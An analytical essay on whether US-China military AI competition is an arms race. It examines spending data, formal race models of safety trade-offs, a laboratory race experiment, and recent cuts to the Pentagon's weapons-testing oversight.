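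Growth was faster over the longer period. After inflation, Chinese military spending rose from $86 billion in 2006 to $335 billion in 2025, or about 7.4 percent a year, according to SIPRI. That rate is well above Wallace's norm but below his threshold. Two decades of such growth have changed the military balance in Asia. But spending roughly kept pace with the Chinese economy, whereas in a classic arms race governments devote a growing share of national income to weapons. CSIS found that the Chinese military's share of national output had stayed at or below about 2 percent for more than twenty years, while the American share averaged about 3.8 percent.

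Some estimates of China's military spending are much higher. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) adjusts for lower Chinese prices and estimates about $471 billion for 2024. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute put spending at $711 billion in 2022, close to the American budget of $742 billion, according to The Bulwark's *China's Getting Ready to Throw Its Weight Around*. Fravel and colleagues warned that analysts often apply price adjustments to the wrong categories and count items for China that they leave out for the United States. A higher estimate does not in itself mean faster growth, because a method that doubles the figure for every year leaves the growth rate unchanged.

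Donald Trump, urging Congress to pass the budget in early December, wrote that China was spending over $4 trillion on its military, including subsidies. That figure is more than five times Eaglen's estimate.

### The December 2026 report on equipment

On December 4, CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* described a study by the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington defense consultancy. The consultancy estimated that the PLA spent $158 billion on equipment procurement in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. By its estimate, China took the lead in 2022, when the gap was about $3 billion.

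The $158 billion is an estimate of what it would cost the United States to buy comparable systems, rather than what China paid, according to Jackie Deal, the consultancy's founder, in *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026). This is a sensible way to compare what two militaries are getting, since a missile made cheaply in China can sink a ship just as well. But the result depends on how good the researchers think each Chinese system is, and a $6 billion lead is only about 4 percent of the total.

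Beijing told the United Nations that equipment took 42.4 percent of its military spending in 2024. As a rough check, that share of SIPRI's total for China that year is about $135 billion, which is lower than the earlier estimate and less than the roughly $152 billion that the consultancy's figures imply for the Pentagon. China may therefore be slightly ahead or slightly behind, depending on the method. Either way, it is buying weapons on nearly the same scale as the United States with a much smaller budget, because the Pentagon spends a larger share of its money on running and maintaining existing forces.

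News coverage contrasted the study with a remark by Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, who considers threat inflation a major problem in assessments of the PLA. But Swaine wrote the remark in June 2022, so he cannot have been judging this study.

The consultancy's account also fits poorly with Wallace's definition of an arms race, which requires both sides to accelerate their spending at the same time. Its researchers wrote that "US spending slowed while PLA spending accelerated."

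### Rivalry or other wars

Even a 42 percent rise would count under Wallace's definition only if the rivalry had caused it. The administration's explanations have varied over time. On December 4 Trump told the Reagan National Defense Forum that China was carrying out the most consequential defense buildup of modern times and that America should stay "far ahead", according to The Korea Times' *Trump pushes for approval of $1.5 trillion defense budget to counter China* (2026). He also complained that American military spending had been at its lowest share of the economy since 1940 and that factories were producing weapons too slowly.

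Hegseth spoke at the same forum a day later and emphasized the war in Iran, which had used up interceptors and missiles. He also mentioned Ukraine, operations in Venezuela and the campaign against drug trafficking. For drones, the Pentagon's main evidence came from Ukraine. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told DefenseScoop that the military needed to learn from how the Ukrainians fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers.

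The Senate appropriators named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea together, and wrote that the operations of 2026 had shown that American munitions stocks were low. They proposed $47.2 billion for additional munitions, more than seven times their figure for drones and counter-drone systems. Replacing missiles fired at Iran is a response to that conflict rather than to China, but the same types of missiles would matter in a war over Taiwan, so the two motives are hard to separate. The rivalry with China probably explains part of the increase, and current wars and domestic politics probably explain much of the rest.

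China's steady increases in military spending suggest a long-term program that its growing economy could pay for. If rivalry with Washington becomes the main cause of the increases, their rate should start to respond to American budgets. Beijing usually announces its military budget in March, and a rise well above 10 percent in 2027 would be much better evidence of an arms race than anything in the figures so far.

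### The security dilemma

Scharre preferred the term "security dilemma", which describes a rivalry in which steps that make one state safer make another less safe. The term has no spending threshold, so it can apply to software that costs little. It also fits how American and Chinese strategists have cited each other's plans as a reason to hurry.

A state in a security dilemma may be right to compete. Scharre drew on Charles Glaser, who pointed out that making a rival less secure can be useful if it deters an attack. But if the rival responds, both may spend a great deal and end up in the same relative position as before. Glaser thought that competing could still be rational in some situations, while in others a state would do better with restraint or arms control.

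The two sides can also end up worse off without spending much if they change how wars are fought. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly out of fear of French work on gas, and its use added to the suffering on both sides without giving either a significant advantage.

The concept fits almost any rivalry between armed states, so it is little help in judging how intense this one is. It can also make the problem sound like a misunderstanding. If Beijing wants the means to take Taiwan, American restraint might reassure it without changing its aims.

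### Competition in speed

The competition most resembles a race in the effort to decide and act faster. Scharre quoted Bob Work, the former deputy defense secretary, asking what the United States should do if its rivals handed decisions to machines that were faster than people, "even if they're bad". An American commander might feel forced to do the same.

Suppose two forces each take ten minutes to identify a threat and respond. One adopts AI and cuts the time to five minutes, and the other soon does the same. Neither is faster than its opponent, but officers on both sides now have half as long to notice an error. Another round of competition could cut the time to one minute.

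Scharre compared this to what biologists call an arms race, in which predators and prey both evolve to run faster and neither gains much. He was willing to speak of an "arms race in speed" in that looser sense. He also compared it to financial markets, where automated trading has contributed to sudden price swings called "flash crashes". Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading, but no authority can halt a war between two states in the same way.

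Work's question assumes that speed can make up for poor judgment. The argument is strongest where a slow response is useless, as in defending a ship against missiles, and militaries have already automated some of those defenses. The assumption is sometimes true in a dogfight too, but it is rarely true of a war plan. For choices such as whether to start a campaign or which city to defend, a good decision an hour later is usually better than a bad one now.

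### No finish line, and discoveries that leak

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson rejected the idea of any race, not just an arms race. They argued that a race needs a finish line. The space race had one in the Moon landing, but military AI is a continuing accumulation of capabilities. In their view, a country could win for good only by using a temporary lead to disable its rival permanently, through conquest, destruction or a threat of annihilation. Arbel and Tokson argued that officials who mean this by winning should say so openly.

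The lack of a finish line in the AI competition is a strong argument against promises of final victory. It is a weaker one against the term "arms race", because arms races have seldom had finish lines either. In the naval race between Britain and Germany, for example, there was no set number of battleships at which one side would have won.

Their other argument is that AI knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up may pull its followers along. They gave several examples:

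- **Publication.** Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.
- **Copying from outputs.** Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models, in order to train their own on the answers.
- **Proof that something works.** OpenAI disclosed little about how it built its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

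Arbel and Tokson acknowledged important exceptions. The United States has kept a lead in stealth aircraft for decades, and a few companies have done so in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique used to make the most advanced chips. These leads depend on factories, enormous investment and practical know-how that engineers can't simply write down. Another possible exception is AI that improves itself, which could turn a small lead into a large one. Arbel and Tokson doubted that the gains would grow fast enough to do this, because electricity and hardware would limit them, but that is a forecast, and AI has often advanced faster than expected.

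The exceptions may cover more of military AI than the two professors allowed. A PLA engineer can download a language model or copy its answers, but has no such access to years of American sonar recordings or the habits of a crew that has trained with a targeting system. In that respect, a working military system is more like a stealth aircraft than a chatbot. Access to knowledge also doesn't guarantee that a country will use it well. Steam engines were widely known by 1890, but Russia had been slow to industrialize. Scharre noted that its income per head rose by only 7 percent between 1830 and 1890, while income per head in Britain and Germany more than doubled.

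Leakage is a good reason to doubt that an American lead in models will last, but a weaker reason to think that it doesn't matter how quickly a military learns to use them. It also weakens the claim that the United States must make every discovery first, since the PLA may have a working version a few months later.

### The case for the label

Officials who call the competition an arms race have rarely defended the term. Will Roper, then the Air Force's acquisition chief, warned in 2020 of a "digital arms race with China", and the White House titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Lewis considered such declarations mostly political rhetoric, used to get funding, criticize a government or win support for measures to reduce risk.

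The arms-race label can still be reasonably defended, because Wallace's test suits expensive weapons such as battleships and may miss a contest in software, which is cheap to copy. A military could transform its targeting for less than the price of one destroyer, barely changing its total budget. Scharre's 0.7 percent figure therefore shows that AI was a small expense, but not that it was a small part of the rivalry. Private investment also makes the totals harder to interpret. Scharre left it out because most of it did not go into weapons. That was fair in 2021, but both militaries now use or seek models that private companies paid to develop.

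A defender of the label could add that the two countries buy similar systems, study each other's plans and cite each other's progress as a reason for more funding. That might be enough under a looser definition with no spending threshold, but ordinary military competition looks much the same. Anyone who drops Wallace's threshold needs another way to recognize unusually rapid growth, such as the number of autonomous weapons each side fields in a year, and neither government publishes that number.

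People who fear military AI have used the term too. In 2015 a group of prominent AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons. They wanted governments to prevent such a race, and they used the phrase to describe how one country's program could set off another's. Scharre shared much of their concern about where the competition might lead, but he thought "arms race" was the wrong name for it.

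## Why a race could lead to less safety

Even if the United States and China are not in an arms race, a military that believes it is in one may cut corners to win. Paul Scharre's *Killer Apps* (2019), a CNAS article for Foreign Affairs, argues that falling behind in AI is a smaller danger to any country than the perception of a race, which could prompt everyone to rush unsafe systems into use. If he is right, officials who exaggerate Chinese progress can do harm, because the people who decide how much testing a system needs act on what they believe about the PLA.

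Scharre developed the point two years later in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Machine learning can fail in new ways that existing test methods were not designed to find, and nobody knows the accident rate of a technology that is still in development. Organizations under pressure may also persuade themselves that a risk is smaller than it is. Scharre expected that militaries could manage these problems more or less satisfactorily without a rival, but that competition might lead them to accept risks they would otherwise refuse, especially in wartime.

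Scharre pointed out that a Pentagon program can take decades overall and still rush its testing, for example to meet a funding deadline. He described a tendency but did not estimate how strong it is. Other researchers have used mathematical models to predict when competition will make people less careful.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

The best-known model comes from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race to build the first truly powerful AI. They were not writing about military software, but thought the model could apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. It has five parts:

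- **Teams.** There are *n* teams in the race.
- **Capability.** Each team has a skill level *c*, a random number between 0 and µ.
- **Safety.** Each team chooses a level of precaution *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.
- **Disaster.** The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
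- **Enmity.** Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else, and a disaster is worth 0 to all. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is a large gain if skill varies between 0 and 0.5 but a small one if it varies between 0 and 10.

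Each team chooses the level of safety that is best for itself, given what the others choose. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds an equal amount of risk in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*).

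Armstrong and colleagues worked out the result for three levels of knowledge. In the formulas below, *K* stands for *en* − *e* + 1.

| What teams know | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(*en*), up to 1 | 1 − µ/(*en*), or 0 if µ ≥ *en* |
| Their own capability, *x* | *x*/*K*, up to 1 | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*K*) if µ < *K*; otherwise *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | For the leader, Δ/*e*, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)); if µ ≥ *e*, add (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) |

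### Two teams, with numbers

For example, two teams with full enmity (*e* = 1) might have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 2.

If neither team knows anything, both choose complete safety, because cutting corners would raise the risk as much as it raised the chance of winning. The stronger team then wins, and the risk is zero.

If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 1.6/2 = 0.8 and wins, with a 20 percent risk of disaster. It thinks it is probably ahead, but it takes some risk in case it isn't.

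If both teams know everything, the weaker team can drop all its precautions and score 1.3. It has nothing to lose by doing so, because it considers defeat as bad as a disaster. To stay in front, the stronger team can give up no more than its lead of 0.3 for safety, so it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

Knowing the rival's capability increases the risk here because the teams are close. If the weaker team's capability were 0.4, the stronger team would see that it led by 1.2 and could take full precautions and still win, while a team that knew only its own capability would still run the 20 percent risk. Averaged over all possible pairs, the risk is 33 percent when teams know only their own capability and 42 percent when they also know their rival's.

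The order can change with other values:

| Range of capability (µ) | Enmity (*e*) | Nothing known | Own capability known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Reducing enmity between teams never makes the race more dangerous, and in the last row it makes openness safer than secrecy. Adding teams usually increases the danger. In the first row, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60 percent when the teams have no information.

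The same formula gives a rough idea of how a mistaken belief about the lead can affect safety. Suppose the stronger team is really 1.2 ahead but its advisers say the lead is 0.3. It will cut its safety to 0.3 and accept a 70 percent risk even though it would have won with every precaution in place, which is the kind of outcome Scharre worries about. The opposite mistake is also dangerous. If the lead is 0.3 and the team thinks it is 1.2, it takes full precautions, its score falls to 0.6, and the rival can overtake it while being much less careful. The model therefore gives a reason to want accurate estimates of the PLA rather than low ones.

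### Luck and secrecy

In the Armstrong model the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the earlier setup for two states and made victory a matter of probability. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

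exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The parameter *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1 and 88 percent if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches the Armstrong model.

They found that decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the time saved by skipping a test does more to improve a state's odds of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When states know each other's capabilities, those far apart compete less and those close together compete harder. In one simulation with high enmity, openness was safer until decisiveness (*m*) reached about 6, and secrecy was safer above that. The warning that knowing a rival's position raises the risk therefore applies mainly to races in which a small lead settles the outcome.

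Emery-Xu and colleagues applied this to the missile gap of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles, hoping the United States would think it was hopelessly behind and give up. But they offered no proof, and American officials, who only suspected that their country was behind, sped up, building more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. This is a good example of a false belief causing a buildup, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because a country can build many missiles without building them carelessly.

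Sputnik is their example of open knowledge between close rivals. President Eisenhower did not make speed a priority for the American satellite program until the Soviet launch in October 1957. An American satellite launch failed that December, and another succeeded in January 1958.

They also warned policymakers that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can make a race more dangerous. Their example was excitement over language models, which is a weaker example now because those models have since improved much faster than most experts expected. The warning still applies to military AI. An official who tells a commander that a few months' lead will decide a war is claiming that *m* is high, and needs evidence for that claim.

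### How well the models fit two militaries

The hostility in these models is a fair description of relations between Washington and Beijing, but several other assumptions fit military AI less well.

A race is more likely to reduce safety when there is a single large prize for winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote that states building a next-generation fighter jet or tank are unlikely to cut many corners on safety, even against a bitter rival, because losing such a race is only slightly worse than winning it. Most of what the Pentagon buys as AI, such as image recognition and maintenance software, is closer to a better tank than to the first atomic bomb. The importance of being first varied even for the bomb. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said that getting the bomb first mattered enormously during the Second World War, but that it is less clear how much coming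 second mattered in the Cold War.

The Armstrong model also assumes that a disaster harms everyone equally. That is roughly true if an AI system helps start a nuclear war. But if a Chinese drone swarm attacks Chinese ships, the PLA suffers and the US Navy benefits. If an accident harms only the side that caused it, a team has less to fear from losing to a reckless rival, whose system may fail. When neither of two teams knows anything and µ and *e* are both 1, the model gives a safety level of 0.5. If a team instead counts its rival's disaster as equal to its own success, the level rises to 0.75 and the risk falls by half. That is a generous assumption, since a rival's accident seldom amounts to victory, but it shows that the model's pessimistic result depends heavily on shared harm.

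The models also assume that a team gives up safety to perform better, but in weapons the two often improve together. For example, a targeting program that mistakes tractors for tanks wastes missiles. Scharre acknowledged that militaries have strong institutional reasons to want robust equipment, and that they often accept a larger, heavier or less convenient device to get it.

This objection is strongest for failures that show up in ordinary use. If a drone crashes every tenth flight, its crew will report the problem within a week. But a warning system may work well through years of exercises and then misread an unusual radar signal during a crisis, when a mistake would do the most harm. Finding such a fault takes long and expensive testing, which a hurried military can skip without noticing any loss of performance. The trade-off between speed and safety is therefore most realistic for rare,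 severe failures, which are also the most likely to harm both countries.

In the Armstrong model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk, but the United States and China will both field AI whoever is ahead. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's choices affect the risk too, the risk rose. Each state received only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it invested less in safety, and the state that was behind tended to be less careful than its rival.

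### A laboratory race

These results describe perfectly rational players. To see how real people behave, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. After five rounds, each extra round had a 20 percent chance of ending the race.

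The player in front at the end won a prize but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Only a winner who had chosen Unsafe could be harmed, just as many military accidents would harm only the careless side.

Both predictions the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

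In further analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that the best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous choice. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. Players who were ahead tended to make safer choices, but the main estimate of this link was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move.

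These results are exploratory, so other researchers need to repeat them. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that people are more careful without one. The players were also internet volunteers playing for small sums, who may not behave as generals would. Still, the result weakens the hope that a military will be careful simply because it would suffer from its own mistakes. It also suggests that each side's view of the other's conduct matters, which makes what officials say relevant.

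### Race talk and real races

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race. Both could lead people to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely, but they call for different remedies. Officials can reduce the danger from the narrative by describing the competition differently, but that will not be enough if the danger comes from real incentives.

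Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, has since drawn a related distinction: people can race without being in a situation that rewards racing. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) gives the example of rival cities that each hurry to pull a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies do. The cities are racing, but whether they should depends on what is inside the horses. The distinction matters when someone uses the race to justify imposing risks on other people, because that justification works only if the prize is real.

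Ó hÉigeartaigh has become more critical of race talk. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that "beliefs matter" and asked what would happen if someone won. By 2026, according to Transformer, Ó hÉigeartaigh was calling the idea of a race toward decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Transformer's writers worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh on a paper about how the technology industry uses the idea.

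There is some evidence that race talk has worked against safety rules. In 2024 a campaign website backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful AI models would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer also reported an example from China. Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

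One remark at a meeting is weak evidence, and both examples concern civilian AI. They show people using the race as an argument against safety measures, but they don't show that either country's military tested less as a result. People can also talk about a race without neglecting safety. Scharre praised Eric Schmidt's commission for urging both faster adoption and better testing, but advised officials to avoid claims of an "AI arms race" because such claims might encourage other states to take shortcuts.

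### Whether a lead buys safety

Supporters of speed respond that a country comfortably ahead can take the time to be careful. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up AI quickly while restricting rivals' access to chips. According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, the aim includes "robust military superiority". On this view, a country that slows down early loses time it would later need for testing.

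The Armstrong model supports part of the answer, because when capabilities are known, the leader's safety rises in direct proportion to its lead. But the leader in the model uses its lead for safety because a disaster would ruin its own prize. A real government might use the time to build more weapons, or decide that the lead is too small to use, as Pete Hegseth's ranking of delay as a greater risk than imperfect alignment suggests.

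A military that is already two years ahead can pause to test, but one that skips tests to gain that lead takes the risk first and may never get far enough ahead to feel secure. Such a lead may be especially hard to reach with AI models. Graylin cites 2025 usage data from a popular programming tool, in which the most-used model changed nearly every month.

Safety also depends on how the laggard reacts. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a state would deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. But a capable laggard facing a bitter enemy might gamble because it is behind, so catching up could reduce the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity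 is low.

An American lead could make American systems safer while persuading the PLA to field its own too early. This is a real concern because China is a capable rival and its relations with Washington are poor. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* raised the more serious possibility that China might act first to prevent Western domination if it took that threat seriously. How Beijing sees an American lead therefore matters as much as the lead's size. If the United States announced that it was seeking dominance, it could lose some of the safety that the lead was meant to provide.

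### Restraint by one side

The other main reply is that if the United States holds back alone, China will take the advantage. This is correct in the Armstrong model, where one side's caution gives little protection if the other side is careless. In the earlier example, two teams have capabilities between 0 and 2. If one takes every precaution and the other takes none, the careful team wins only if its capability is more than 1 higher, which happens one time in eight. The other seven times, the careless team wins and causes a disaster.

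The reply is much weaker against what Scharre proposed. He wanted the United States to keep competing in military AI while testing its systems properly. He wrote that admitting the risks of AI does not require giving it up, just as admitting the risks of nuclear weapons does not require unilateral disarmament. If a test finds that a targeting program fails in fog, fixing it delays the weapon but makes it better. And since both countries field AI, testing by the United States removes causes of accidental escalation on its own side even if the PLA does nothing.

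One-sided restraint is a real disadvantage when a long test leaves troops without a useful tool, or when a government gives up a kind of weapon altogether. An agreement would be better than acting alone in those cases, and some recent models suggest that self-interest could be enough to support one. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they cannot observe each other well, each waits for the other to give up first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines when two countries would choose a moratorium on superintelligence over a race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The answer depends partly on the size of the winner's advantage, so officials who overstate that advantage make an agreement look less attractive than it is.

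*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a trade in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcement if both sides gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. But when the rewards of being first are high, the pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

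All these agreements depend on each side seeing what the other is doing, which is hard with software. Scharre suggested that states start more modestly, by voluntarily explaining how they test military AI without revealing the systems themselves. A written procedure proves little, since a military can publish one and ignore it. Test ranges and trained staff are more convincing because they cost money, and a country that invests in them gets more reliable weapons even if its rival doesn't do the same.

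## Whether the Pentagon has cut corners on safety

The models and the laboratory experiment suggest that a military in a race may take fewer precautions, but the Pentagon's record only partly fits that prediction. Since 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has cut most of the civilian staff at the Pentagon's independent testing office and most of the staff working to prevent civilian deaths. In February 2026, an American strike on a school in Iran killed more than 150 people, most of them children. But Hegseth justified the testing cuts on grounds of cost and efficiency, not competition with China, and the strike took place in a war against a different country.

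The race framing is fully to blame for a failure only if the Pentagon removed or skipped a safeguard, officials did so because of competition, and harm followed. None of the best-known cases clearly meets all three conditions:

| Case | Did the Pentagon drop a safeguard? | Did officials cite competition? | Did harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-22 aircraft, before 2000 | Yes, 70 of 103 planned tests of one hazard | No, a funding deadline | Yes, 19 deaths |
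| Testing office, 2025 | Yes, most of its civilian posts | No, cost and efficiency | No public evidence |
| Barrier Removal Board, 2026 | It can waive rules, but its decisions are obscure | Yes | No public evidence |
| Anthropic dispute, 2026 | It tried to remove a supplier's limits | In part | No public evidence |
| Minab school strike, 2026 | Yes, staff and checks on old intelligence | No | Yes, more than 150 deaths |

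### The V-22 Osprey

The Pentagon was skipping tests long before anyone worried about Chinese AI. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* recounts that four crashes killed 30 service members during the development of the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. The April 2000 crash killed 19 and involved a vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends so fast that it sinks into its own turbulent air and loses lift. The program had planned 103 tests of this hazard but ran 33. Government auditors blamed "schedule pressures", and the program manager said that meeting a funding deadline had been "more important than making sure we'd done all the testing we could."

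No foreign rival set that deadline. The Pentagon can evidently rush a test for budget reasons alone, so a cut in testing today isn't by itself a sign that officials are racing China. Nor does an accident prove that somebody skipped a test. Accidents accounted for nearly 32 percent of American military deaths between 2006 and 2020, and the armed forces regard many of them as an unavoidable part of preparing for war. The V-22 is a stronger case than most because the missing tests concerned the same hazard that later killed people, though nobody can be sure that the other 70 would have prevented the crash.

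### Safeguards from 2020 to 2023

Between 2020 and 2023, officials cited China as a reason to move faster while also adding safeguards for military AI. Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, six months before the speech in which he called China the pacing threat for the whole department. The principles commit the military to AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

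In May 2021, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered a framework for testing AI that would include real-time monitoring and feedback from users. In 2022 she signed a plan for responsible AI. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, notes that under the plan, neither an ethics review before purchase nor a last check before fielding would be enough.

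In January 2023 Hicks approved a revision of the department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. The revised directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them, although the department can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. In August 2023 Hicks announced the Replicator drone initiative, which these rules could slow down.

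This record counts against the critique that talk of competition weakens safety rules, because the rules got stronger in these years. Officials might have done even more without a rival, but there is no way to check.

Having rules does not ensure good testing, though. In 2019 the research organization RAND found the Pentagon's AI testing methods "nowhere close" to ensuring performance and safety. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, still found problems with the Pentagon's test policies for weapons in general. GAO made 13 recommendations, including bringing testers in earlier and testing in repeated short rounds. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven and partly with five.

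A 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems contains one of the more practical safeguards. According to Courtney, it requires government testers to use data independent of the contractor's training data. This matters because an AI system can do well on examples it has already seen and badly on new ones. Within about a year, the office that issued the manual had lost most of its civilian posts.

### Cuts to the testing office

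The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic tests of major weapons. Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an antiaircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed its tests. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, so the service that wants to buy a weapon is not the only judge of whether it works.

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered a reorganization that cut the office's authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to a GAO audit cited in a letter from Democratic lawmakers that Senator Warren's office (2026) released. The breakdown by unit in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) totals only 89 posts before the cut, so it apparently omits some. It shows a partial recovery to 45 posts by January 2026. The cyber unit had recovered to nine of its ten posts, but the land warfare unit had only five of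 its 19.

Hegseth also ended the contractor support the office relied on. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, received a notice ending all its work for the office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. The institute kept the central store of test data, and the office's remaining staff lost access to it for about two months.

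The office had 265 weapons programs on its oversight list in fiscal year 2024 and 173 a year later, a drop GAO attributed to several factors. Staff still told the auditors that they had more programs to oversee than before, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. The auditors concluded that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". They also heard concerns that the military services might be using a fast-track route for new weapons to avoid operational testing. In February 2026, only 15 of about 110 programs on that route were on the office's list.

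Hegseth's reasons had little to do with China. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that hindered quick deployment of the best systems. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he expected to save $300 million a year. The department later acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had taken part in the review. Speed was one motive, but a defense secretary could want faster deliveries even without an arms race.

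The cuts may have removed some waste. GAO found that the changes streamlined some of the office's work, and it made no formal recommendations. But the Pentagon has not published an analysis to support the decision. Congress asked the office to report on the effects within 60 days of passing the 2026 spending law, but the office had not done so by May, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

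There is no public evidence that a weapon has failed because of the cuts, but this is limited reassurance because the office's job was to find such faults. By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had also removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, making it harder for outsiders to learn about faults in any weapon, with or without AI.

### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

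The link to competition is much clearer for the Barrier Removal Board, which Hegseth set up in his January 2026 memorandum because he thought the military was in a race. The public knows very little about which requirements the board has waived, so its effect on safety is harder to judge. Courtney describes it as dealing with obstacles case by case as they arise.

The board cannot override statutes, so it cannot abolish the testing office or waive several AI provisions in the defense act that President Trump signed in December 2025. The act requires a department-wide policy on AI security that covers threats such as model tampering and data leaks. It also requires a team to develop standards for the performance, testing and ethical use of AI models.

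The 2020 principles, 2022 plan, 2023 directive and 2024 manual are department policy, not law. The board could presumably set any of them aside for a particular program. A few officials could therefore suspend most of the safeguards that count against the critique, and they could do so without telling the public.

The Pentagon is under pressure to cut corners on safety. Courtney found that a new system usually takes three to six months, and sometimes longer, to get security approval for military networks, but Hegseth's deadline is 30 days. Meeting it would require either much more efficient approvals or shorter checks.

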